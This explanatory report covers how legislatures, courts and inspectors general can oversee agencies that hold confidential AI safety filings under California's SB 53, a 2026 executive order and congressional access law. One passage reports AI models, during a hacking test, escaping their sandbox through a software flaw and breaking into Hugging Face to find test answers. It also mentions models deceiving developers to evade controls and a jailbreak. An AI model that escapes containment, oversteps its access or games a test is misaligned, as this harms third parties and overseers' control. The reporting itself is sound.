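# Oversight of Agencies That Hold Confidential AI Safety Information: Legislatures, Courts and Inspectors General

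## What confidential AI safety information do agencies hold, and what would checking them mean?

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now give governments safety information that the public cannot see. Laws such as California's SB 53 of 2025 require them to provide some of it. They provide some by agreement, for example by letting a small unit of the US Commerce Department test their models before release. The agency that receives a confidential filing is often the only body outside the company that knows its contents. Agencies ordinarily answer to legislatures, courts, public auditors, and inspectors general, who are officials inside an agency who audit and investigate it. How well these overseers can check an agency that holds confidential AI filings depends on what the filings contain, who may read them, and what the overseer is trying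 to find out.

### Inside a filing

An incident report under SB 53 can be very short. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a "critical safety incident", a short, plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally at the time. The developer must file it with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering the incident. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The National Law Review lists the qualifying incidents: theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over it, if either causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that occurs; and a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls.

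Cal OES also receives summaries of risk assessments. Large developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, and they must send the office a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from that use. Summaries are due every three months by default, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but a developer may set another "reasonable schedule". The definition of catastrophic risk reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers mass harm from several causes, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. An analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment to the bill that removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and substituted confidential summaries.

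The nearest public equivalent to what a detailed filing might hold is OpenAI's account of an incident in July 2026, which KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* retells. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The test environment had no route to the internet except an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they had reasoned the test answers might be. A full report filed before the repairs would have described a working route into a company's network.

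At an August hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru of Anthropic told California legislators that about 50 organisations found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in widely used software in the first month of Anthropic's Glasswing programme. She said that fixing such flaws fast enough is now harder than finding them. A filing that lists the flaws a model has found is useful to an attacker until engineers fix them.

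Rivals could learn from the same filing, since a risk summary can show that an unreleased model exists, roughly what it can do and what its developer uses it for. Companies also have a less respectable interest in secrecy, because a frank account of an accident is embarrassing and may end up as evidence. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Embarrassment is not a legal ground for secrecy, but an outsider who cannot read the document cannot tell which interest the secrecy serves.

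### Three grounds for secrecy

The executive classifies information that it judges would harm national security if disclosed. Reading it normally requires a security clearance and a need to know the particular material. Members of Congress and federal judges have access by virtue of their office, but their staff need clearances. The White House's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, extended classification to AI testing through a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". But Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that developers without clearances may not learn how their own models scored, and that many security professionals at critical infrastructure companies will not know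 either.

Confidential business information covers trade secrets and commercial information that statutes protect, whether or not it is classified. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority. To read it, a person needs an official duty or company consent that covers the material, and a security clearance provides neither. Much of the Commerce Department's testing involves this kind of information. The responsible unit is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence; it was CAISI until autumn 2026 and the AI Safety Institute before June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists the unit's 2025 tasks, which include leading unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements. According to a May 2026 CAISI press release, the agreements also support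 testing in classified environments, with evaluators from across government. The government may therefore hold one model's results partly as trade secrets and partly as classified information, and an overseer with every clearance could still be refused access on commercial grounds.

An exemption from public-records law is weaker than either. It removes the public's right to demand a document but does not by itself bar the agency from disclosing it. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and reports from whistleblowing employees, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Cal OES or the attorney general may pass incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. That permission does not mention the internal-use summaries. Cal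 OES must limit access to those summaries to personnel with a specific need to know, and the statute does not specify whether a legislator could qualify.

At the federal level, the exemptions follow from the other two grounds. Hickok objects that Executive Order 14409 leaves no way to obtain the benchmark or its results through freedom-of-information requests. This is probably right in practice, but the order never mentions such requests. The obstacle is the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for classified information and confidential commercial information. A requester can ask a court to decide whether an exemption applies.

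### Who holds what

California was the first state with a law of this kind. New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, and Illinois passed Senate Bill 315 in 2026, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) recounts. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models for all EU member states.

| Holding agency | What it receives | Must developers file? | Source |
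|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US Commerce Department) | Models to test before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | No: voluntary agreements | CAISI |
| National Security Agency, under Executive Order 14409 | Results of the classified cyber benchmark, from which its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | No: voluntary framework | White House |
| Cal OES | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Yes: SB 53 | Counsel Stack |
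| State offices under the New York and Illinois laws | Safety information under laws similar to SB 53; Illinois also requires third-party safety audits | Yes: state law | KTVU |
| EU AI Office | Serious-incident reports and technical documentation | Yes: EU AI Act | EU AI Act |

All five major US developers give the Commerce Department early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, which also notes that the testing centre lacks permanent legal standing. Because these arrangements are voluntary, developers can withdraw, which gives the agency a reason to avoid displeasing them. An overseer would want to know whether this affects what the agency records.

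A different weakness of compulsory filing is that the law must define which events count. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The statute excludes events that occur during safety evaluations, and OpenAI's models were undergoing one. California therefore required no filing for the first cyberattack by AI agents that any US company disclosed.

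### Judging an agency that keeps the evidence

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Other legislators face the same difficulty when an agency tells them it has received no incident reports. There may have been no incidents, companies may have had incidents and not reported them, or the agency may have read the reporting threshold so narrowly that no incident meets it. A legislator cannot tell from the agency's answer which explanation is right, and the agency has an interest in which one she believes. In the Hugging Face case, she could at least compare Snow's judgement with OpenAI's published account, but if the only account had been a confidential filing, she would have had only Cal OES's description of it.

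The same difficulty arises in Washington. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Critics told the AP that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. The accounts are anonymous and second-hand, and they do not establish that anyone has changed a finding. To rule that out, an overseer would need the testers' original written findings.

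(The holding agency may itself know too little. California's attorney general says that the full scope of OpenAI's security incidents is unknown because the company has not answered his office's detailed questions, the Los Angeles Times reported. That is a gap between developer and government. An overseer of the agency has to work out whether it is looking at that gap or at a second one, between what the agency knows and what it tells.)

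An overseer who does get access has four things to find out:

1. Does the agency read the filings and act on them? SB 53 says that Cal OES "shall" review developers' incident reports and "may" review those from the public, but it does not oblige the office to respond to a worrying one. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report written with a dozen co-authors, counts the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's handling of AI risk for years. In Washington the question reaches beyond the testers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before it went offline under export controls, with little influence on the decision, and that nobody in government is legally obliged to listen to it.

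2. Does it protect them? A model with its safeguards removed is a worse thing to lose than a written summary. The evidence here is mundane: where the agency stores the material, who has opened it, and what happened after any breach.

3. Does it use them lawfully? Executive Order 14409 provides for limits on how the government may use the models it receives. It also has officials help to choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to them, and Hickok fears that such powers let an administration make winners and losers. An overseer would trace who received a developer's information and what decisions followed.

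4. Does it describe them truthfully? From January 2027 Cal OES must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated incident information. Legislators can test such a summary only against the filings underneath it.

An agency can do well on one of these and badly on another. Filings that nobody reads are fairly safe from leaks. Giving more staff access improves the chance that someone notices a danger, but it also increases the number of people who could leak the information.

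### Patrols and alarms

Overseers have different powers. A legislature can hold hearings, demand documents and cut budgets. A court can act only when someone brings a case. An inspector general reports both to the head of the agency and to the legislature, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress. Each needs either an access right, which is a legal power to obtain information from the agency, or a reporting duty, which requires the agency to provide information without being asked. Hickok observes that Executive Order 14409 neither requires an unclassified summary to be sent to Congress nor gives the GAO a role. The GAO's general audit powers come from statute, though, so the order's failure to mention them does not remove them.

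In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight, in terms that scholars still use. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative to find and deter violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what an agency does, complain about it, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or the legislature. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress have good reason to prefer fire alarms, because complaints direct them to conduct that bothers someone, while patrols use up time on conduct that troubles no constituent.

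Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to report problems, works badly when outsiders cannot see the problems. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group could check because the assessments were supposed to be public. If OpenAI had instead been required to submit them confidentially to Cal OES, the group could not have known whether it had done so.

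Some people could still raise an alarm about a holding agency. A developer would complain if officials leaked its trade secrets or passed them to a rival, but it has no such motive if they leave its alarming risk summary unread or describe the industry too favorably in public. SB 53 protects developers' employees who report dangers at their own company, but those employees cannot see what happens to a filing after the agency receives it. Agency staff can, but they risk their jobs by talking. The Associated Press's two sources had both left government, and they asked for anonymity to protect colleagues who still worked there. An overseer is therefore most likely to receive complaints about leaks and misuse. It will mostly have to rely on patrols to learn whether officials read the filings and describe them honestly.

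## What happened when the US government kept its AI testing rules secret in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration wrote rules for testing frontier models before release but did not publish them. During the same months, its testing unit stopped publishing results, and a government directive led Anthropic to take two models offline. Members of Congress from both parties responded mainly with letters. Part of this account is based on signed documents, and the rest comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

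### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Most of it concerns defending computer systems against hackers, but section 3 deals with frontier models. That section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until 1 August to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers.

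The White House text sets out the procedure. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides where the threshold lies, after consulting officials who include the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Hickok takes the order to give the NSA director the final call on each model as well, which is probably how it works in practice. If the model meets the threshold, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials can help to choose those partners. (News reports often describe this as 30 days before release. Under the text, the period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.)

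Developers can decline, and the order states that section 3 authorises no mandatory licence or clearance for new models. A draft that Trump walked away from in May gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the final version to Senator Mark Warner at a hearing on 3 June, saying it struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety" and disputing that the White House had scaled it back (FedScoop, 2026).

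The order does not require a report to Congress, as Hickok objected, but it does not forbid one, and any reporting duties in existing statutes still apply. In July, the Congressional Research Service's briefing for legislators, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined. It also warned that federal systems could become a target if they held sensitive details of many models.

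The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which governs how developers and agencies deal with each other. Officials later withheld the framework although the order did not require them to. They may have classified parts of it under other authority.

### The testers stop publishing, and two models go offline

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISSI (then still CAISI), to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. The unit could keep testing internally. Officials had also made it take down an announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. The article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, attributed all this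 to unnamed people familiar with the matter. In her published reply, a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction and said that the whole administration was working closely together.

The Associated Press's November report, which La Nación also published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, corroborates the halt and adds that Congress began asking in August why it happened. The anonymous accounts are still the only source for who gave the instruction and why.

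The centre was in a weak position to object. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. In April the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher who had started days earlier, to resign. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic, the Wall Street Journal reported. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as its acting director.

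On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Five senators later set out the sequence of events in a letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. According to the senators, the concern was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards. The department and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days. A set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June.

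OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after what the senators called "discussions with the Administration". *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) describes this as a government request, a stronger claim than the senators made.

None of this contradicted the executive order. The order's assurance about mandatory clearance covers only section 3, and the Commerce Department was using export-control powers delegated by Congress. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model now knew that the government could also force one offline.

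Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had already warned that the government's say over early access could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic was in such a conflict, suing to overturn the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. These accounts contain no evidence that the dispute influenced the June directive, and the senators acknowledged that officials may have had real security concerns. An overseer would need the department's record of why it acted to determine whether the dispute played a part.

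On 8 June, before the directive, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee to call Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). As the committee's senior Democrat, she could only ask, because the majority controls hearings and subpoenas. On 26 June, while the models were still offline, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, in a letter that Senator Budd's office (2026) published. Budd supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISSI publish its research "to the extent possible", because its public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

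### The unpublished framework

The administration met its August deadline. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

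It is unclear whether the developers had read the framework. According to Gioino, Politico reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August, citing unnamed people, that those three companies and Meta had yet to see details. Both accounts could be true if the companies saw a draft but not the final text. If Politico's account is right, three of the companies subject to the rules had a chance to suggest edits before the public had seen any of the text.

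The senators' letter about the June events also dates from 3 August. Its signatories were Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, all Democrats. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, on nine subjects:

1. the public process and standards for deciding that a model is a national security risk;
2. the legal authority for restricting models, including the use of export controls against foreign nationals inside the country;
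3. the agencies and officials who evaluate the risk and make the decisions;
4. whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking;
5. how an affected company can contest a decision;
6. the criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions;
7. the legal authority for changes to a model that officials ask for, formally or informally, and how officials record those requests;
8. how the government will avoid cutting off customers, allies and infrastructure operators;
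9. whether its actions so far could push customers towards Chinese models.

The question about record-keeping may matter most to a later overseer, because if an official phones a developer to ask for a change to a model and nobody writes it down, an auditor or committee will have no document to demand. The senators' worry about Chinese models is less well supported. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Gioino that companies choose those models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, though he agreed that the administration's unpredictability made things worse.

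The 30 days ran out in early September. Neither side appears to have published a reply, although an unpublished one may exist.

As of 10 September the framework was still confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the White House had not responded to repeated requests for comment. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review, or even to disclose that one took place. The public knew that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. He called the process "productive", though he was judging a review of his own company's model.

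The clearest argument for secrecy comes from Hickok, a critic of the order, who grants that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A published test might also let a developer tune a model to score just below the threshold. These are good reasons to hide the test, and probably the threshold, but much weaker reasons to hide how agencies protect a model during the 30 days, who may use it, or how officials choose the trusted partners.

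Critics outside government made a similar distinction. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Trump on 9 September with 27 other organisations, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework, but they wanted to see its "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". Publishing the standards could be a problem, because a standard that specifies a score would reveal part of the benchmark. The groups also argued that Congress needs full access in order to legislate, and that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage. Others have filed a freedom-of-information suit over the framework.

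On 24 September, Senator Todd Young, a Republican, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to propose that the National Security Council hold formal discussions with AI developers and cyber experts (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). Those discussions would inform the executive branch rather than Congress.

Several of these letter-writers belong to the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA. Warner is its vice chair, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Young and Kelly are members, according to Young's office's *Young, Kelly Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*. Their public letters do not show that the committee had learned nothing in private, because a senator who has had a classified briefing cannot quote it and may still want public rules.

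### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a task force on AI, which he now prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to send the president its recommendations for overseeing the technology.

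Clayton said on 17 October that a central priority was how companies report incidents, and that the force was considering making such reports mandatory. He gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents submitting incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Mandatory reporting would give federal agencies information they now get only when a developer chooses to share it. It would probably also create more confidential filings that somebody has to check.

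Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that Clayton's appointment fits a pattern. In his view the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Meanwhile, two Democratic senators wrote to officials to ask how far industry had influenced the framework. It was still unreleased on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported the letter. No reply appears to be public.

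A week after the force began, on 12 October, the technology news site The Information reported that the White House planned to take closer control of the testers by moving three senior CAISSI officials there to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA relayed the story. A senior Commerce official told the site that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If that is right, Cairncross already had a part in running the centre when, by the Wall Street Journal's account, he told it to stop publishing. In November, the Associated Press's sources described a looser arrangement, with an informal reporting line. Both accounts rest on unnamed officials.

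An unnamed White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department prompted the move, because they had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. The centre's apparent lack of influence over the June directive lends this some support. Testers who work beside the president's advisers are harder to ignore, and perhaps to underfund. But advisers who must defend a decision to release or restrict a model have an interest in what the test report concludes. The move could also take the testers' work further from the Commerce Department's inspector general, and White House offices have no inspector general of their own.

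On 2 December the government did publish a conclusion drawn from developers' disclosures, in a joint statement from Cairncross's office, the NSA and CISA. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, American developers had recently disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the affected systems. Naming them might help attackers, but without the names a bank cannot tell whether it uses any of them, and outside cryptographers cannot test the conclusion.

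The next day members of the task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones concerns what the government does with the information that companies give it.

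## Can Congress see what companies told an agency in confidence?

Most members of Congress who wrote to the administration about AI testing in 2026 could ask for documents but could not force officials to produce them. American law gives a committee much stronger rights than its individual members. Companies have tried several times to stop agencies from giving their trade secrets to committees, and the courts have sided with the committees. It is harder for a committee to get documents when the administration itself refuses to provide them.

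### The power to investigate

The US Constitution does not mention congressional investigations. The Supreme Court derived the power to conduct them from the power to make laws, in McGrain v. Daugherty (1927). The Senate suspected that the Attorney General had failed to prosecute antitrust offenders, and a witness refused to comply with its inquiry. The Court reasoned that a legislature cannot legislate wisely without information, and that it must often get the information from others, as the D.C. Circuit's *Maloney v. Murphy* (2020) recounts. (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears most of these disputes.)

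Congress can investigate only subjects on which it could legislate, and the Supreme Court ruled in Watkins v. United States (1957) that it may not expose people merely for the sake of exposure. An inquiry into AI testing should meet both conditions easily, since Congress could make the tests compulsory, abolish them or pay for more of them. In Trump v. Mazars (2020) the Court set a stricter standard for subpoenas that seek a president's personal papers, which should not apply to a developer's test results.

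### What the secrecy statutes leave open

The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions let agencies refuse requests from the public, but an agency cannot cite them to refuse a congressional committee's request. The Act states, "This section is not authority to withhold information from Congress" (5 U.S.C. 552(d), reproduced in POGO's *5 USC §552*). This clause does not settle whether some other law requires secrecy, as the Congressional Research Service (2020) points out.

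For AI filings, the other law is usually the Trade Secrets Act, which forbids disclosures "not authorized by law", as reprinted in NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information*. Some confidentiality statutes state explicitly whether a committee's request counts as authorization. Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos. Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022) quotes one that exempts disclosures to either chamber or to any committee. A Department of Justice opinion quotes another, which refers to the Trade Secrets Act and adds that nothing in it lets officials withhold information from authorized committees.

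A company could argue from such clauses that Congress grants itself access explicitly when it wants it, and did not do so in the Trade Secrets Act. A committee could reply that the clauses only confirm the access everyone already assumed Congress had. The Department of Justice (1999) read "authorized by law" broadly when it approved one financial regulator's plan to share companies' proprietary information with others, though that opinion concerned agencies rather than Congress. The best guidance comes from three cases about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose own statute barred it from making trade secrets public.

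### Gas, uranium and insulation

In October 1975 Representative John Moss asked the FTC for data on natural gas reserves. He wrote as an ordinary member of Congress, and the Commission treated his letter as a freedom-of-information request and refused it. About three weeks later he asked again as chairman of an investigations subcommittee, and the Commission agreed. Ashland Oil, whose reserve estimates were in the files, sued to stop the transfer. It argued that anything the subcommittee received would inevitably become public.

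In the D.C. Circuit's *Ashland Oil, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1976), the majority rejected that argument. It held that courts must presume that committees will handle secrets responsibly, and that Ashland had not shown that this one would publish them. The Commission could hand over the data in response to a subpoena or a formal request. Judge George MacKinnon dissented because he thought the later subpoena was invalid under House rules and the government had relied on nothing else to justify disclosure.

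MacKinnon wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Exxon Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978). Three companies had given the Commission data on their uranium holdings, including the expected yield of individual mines, and a Senate antitrust subcommittee wanted to see it. The companies no longer disputed that Congress could have the data. They wanted ten days' notice before any transfer and an assurance that the subcommittee would publish nothing without a majority vote.

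The court refused both. It reasoned that a compulsory delay would nearly cancel the committee's request for as long as it lasted, and that judges should not write a committee's voting rules. Giving a secret to a committee does not publish it, so the secret keeps its value. However, MacKinnon required a formal request from a committee, a subcommittee or a chair acting within an authorized investigation. The "casual request of individual Congressmen" was not enough to release a trade secret.

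Two smaller points in the Exxon opinion matter more for AI than they did for uranium. The court said an agency may tell members and their staff in general terms what information it holds before any formal demand, because the agency knows its files better than they do. A committee that has never seen an AI filing needs that help to know what to ask for. The court also made an exception for information an agency obtained by promising the company advance notice. If one of CAISI's voluntary testing agreements promises notice, the developer could hold the Commerce Department to that promise and gain time to object.

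In *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation* (1980), the Commission was investigating three insulation manufacturers and had promised to give them ten days' notice of a congressional request where possible. A trial judge also ordered the Commission to telephone the company at once about each request and to verify that the request followed congressional rules. The D.C. Circuit struck out both additions and stated that the Commission "may not deny Congress access" to confidential documents, including trade secrets. Judge Patricia Wald would have kept both because she thought the verification rule only carried out what the earlier *Exxon* decision had required.

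These rulings strongly support a committee when a developer tries to keep its test results from Congress, but they help less if the Commerce Department itself refuses to share them. In Ashland and Exxon, the FTC was willing to share the information and the companies were trying to stop it, so neither court had to order an unwilling agency to disclose anything. The FTC was also a special case because Congress had created it partly to investigate on Congress's behalf, and it treated committee letters as binding. At the Ashland argument, the Justice Department's lawyer declined to say whether other agencies had to obey anything short of a subpoena, so a committee that wants CAISI's files would be wise to issue one.

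### Chairs and everyone else

Moss's two letters still describe how the executive branch sorts requests from Congress. Talebian (2022), a Justice Department official's written exchange with senators, summarizes the department's 1984 guidance. It tells agencies that they cannot withhold exempt records from a committee or a chair with jurisdiction unless there is a specially authorized claim of executive privilege. Individual members get no special access, but the department advised agencies not to refuse lightly when a member needs records for official work.

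The department took a harder line in May 2017, when the Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* concluded that individual members, including a committee's senior minority member, have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or committee delegates it to them. The executive must respond to a chair's request by negotiating towards an arrangement that meets both sides' needs, but it has no such duty to other members. Agencies generally answer those members' letters with the information that any member of the public could get.

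Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected to an opinion that favoured chairs like himself, calling it "nonsense". He blocked the nominee to lead the office that wrote it until the White House said the opinion was not administration policy and promised its best efforts to answer all members. Rapallo (2026) recounts this in *How the Senate Should Use the AG Nomination to Reclaim Congress's Authority* and argues that the opinion mistook a political distinction for a legal one. A chair's letter is no more enforceable than a minority member's until a subpoena follows, and any committee member can propose a subpoena and try to win the vote. Representative Summer Lee, a Democrat, won a vote to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein over the chair's opposition.

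Rapallo, a former Democratic staff director of the House Oversight Committee, is right about the letters. But many chairs can issue a subpoena without a vote, and officials who receive a chair's letter know it. Minority letters are easier to ignore. In *Whitehouse Releases Outstanding DOJ Oversight Requests Ahead of Nomination Hearing* (July 2026), the office of Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, complained that the Justice Department had ignored his requests or answered them incompletely.

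One statute does give a minority of a committee's members their own right to information. Under 5 U.S.C. 2954, an agency "shall submit" information within the committee's jurisdiction if seven members of the House Oversight Committee or five members of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee ask for it. Congress enacted the rule in 1928, when it repealed 128 statutes that had required agencies to send it routine reports. Five senators signed the August 2026 letter about AI restrictions, but the rule counts only members of the named committee.

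Nobody knows whether a court would enforce the rule. In February 2017 eight House Democrats used it to ask the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property, about Donald Trump's lease of a government building for his Washington hotel. The GSA had released lease records under the same statute shortly before Trump became president, but this time it refused in a one-page letter that did not mention the statute. A trial judge dismissed the members' lawsuit, ruling that they had suffered no injury that would allow them to sue. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in Maloney v. Murphy in 2020, comparing the members to anyone who makes a freedom-of-information request and does not receive information they are legally entitled to.

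That decision settled only whether the members could sue. The Supreme Court took the case before any court ruled on whether they were entitled to the records, and the members, who by then had most of what they wanted, dropped it. According to the Supreme Court's docket for *Carnahan v. Maloney* (2022), the Court then vacated the D.C. Circuit's judgment on 26 June 2023, over Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent. The appeals court's reasoning is therefore no longer binding, though it may still persuade a judge. When eight Senate Democrats invoked the rule in 2025 to demand the Epstein files, the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in *Senate Democrats Invoke Rare Rule to Demand Epstein Files From DOJ* (2025) that it expected the Justice Department to refuse.

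A simpler fix would be to amend the freedom-of-information clause. Americans for Prosperity's *Turning transparency into secrecy* proposes adding "or any member thereof" after "Congress", a change the House has passed once. This change would stop agencies from using the Act's exemptions against individual members, though the Trade Secrets Act and the classification rules would still apply.

### When the agency still refuses

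Officials sometimes disobey subpoenas. In March 2026 three senior House Democrats, Raskin, Garcia and Jayapal (2026), accused the Justice Department of "actively defying" Lee's subpoena, the Oversight Committee's demand for the unredacted Epstein files.

Congress can hold the official in contempt, which is a crime, but it must refer the case to a federal prosecutor, who works for the same president as the official. A committee can instead sue. In a 2020 case about former White House counsel Don McGahn, the D.C. Circuit recognized that a House committee could sue to enforce a subpoena (Midpage, *Carolyn Maloney v. Emily Murphy*, 2020). The minority cannot start such a suit in the name of its chamber. Senate Democrats, for example, needed Republican votes to have the Senate sue over the Epstein files (Senate Democrats, *As Trump Justice Department Continues to Illegally Hide Full Epstein Files*).

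Control of funding is Congress's older means of pressure. A Department of Justice history of executive refusals quotes the view that Congress gets most of what it asks for because agencies want to stay on good terms with the committees that fund them. This pressure works poorly against CAISSI because its budget is already small, and cutting it would punish the testers for a decision that the Commerce Secretary or the White House probably made. A condition on the Commerce Department's wider budget would put pressure on those officials instead, but it needs a bill that the president will sign.

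The president can also claim executive privilege, which protects certain confidential communications within the executive branch. The claim would be strongest for advice that officials gave the White House about whether to restrict a model. It would be weaker for a table of test scores, which is a factual record. A test report that an adviser rewrote falls somewhere between, and a committee that suspected tampering would want that document most.

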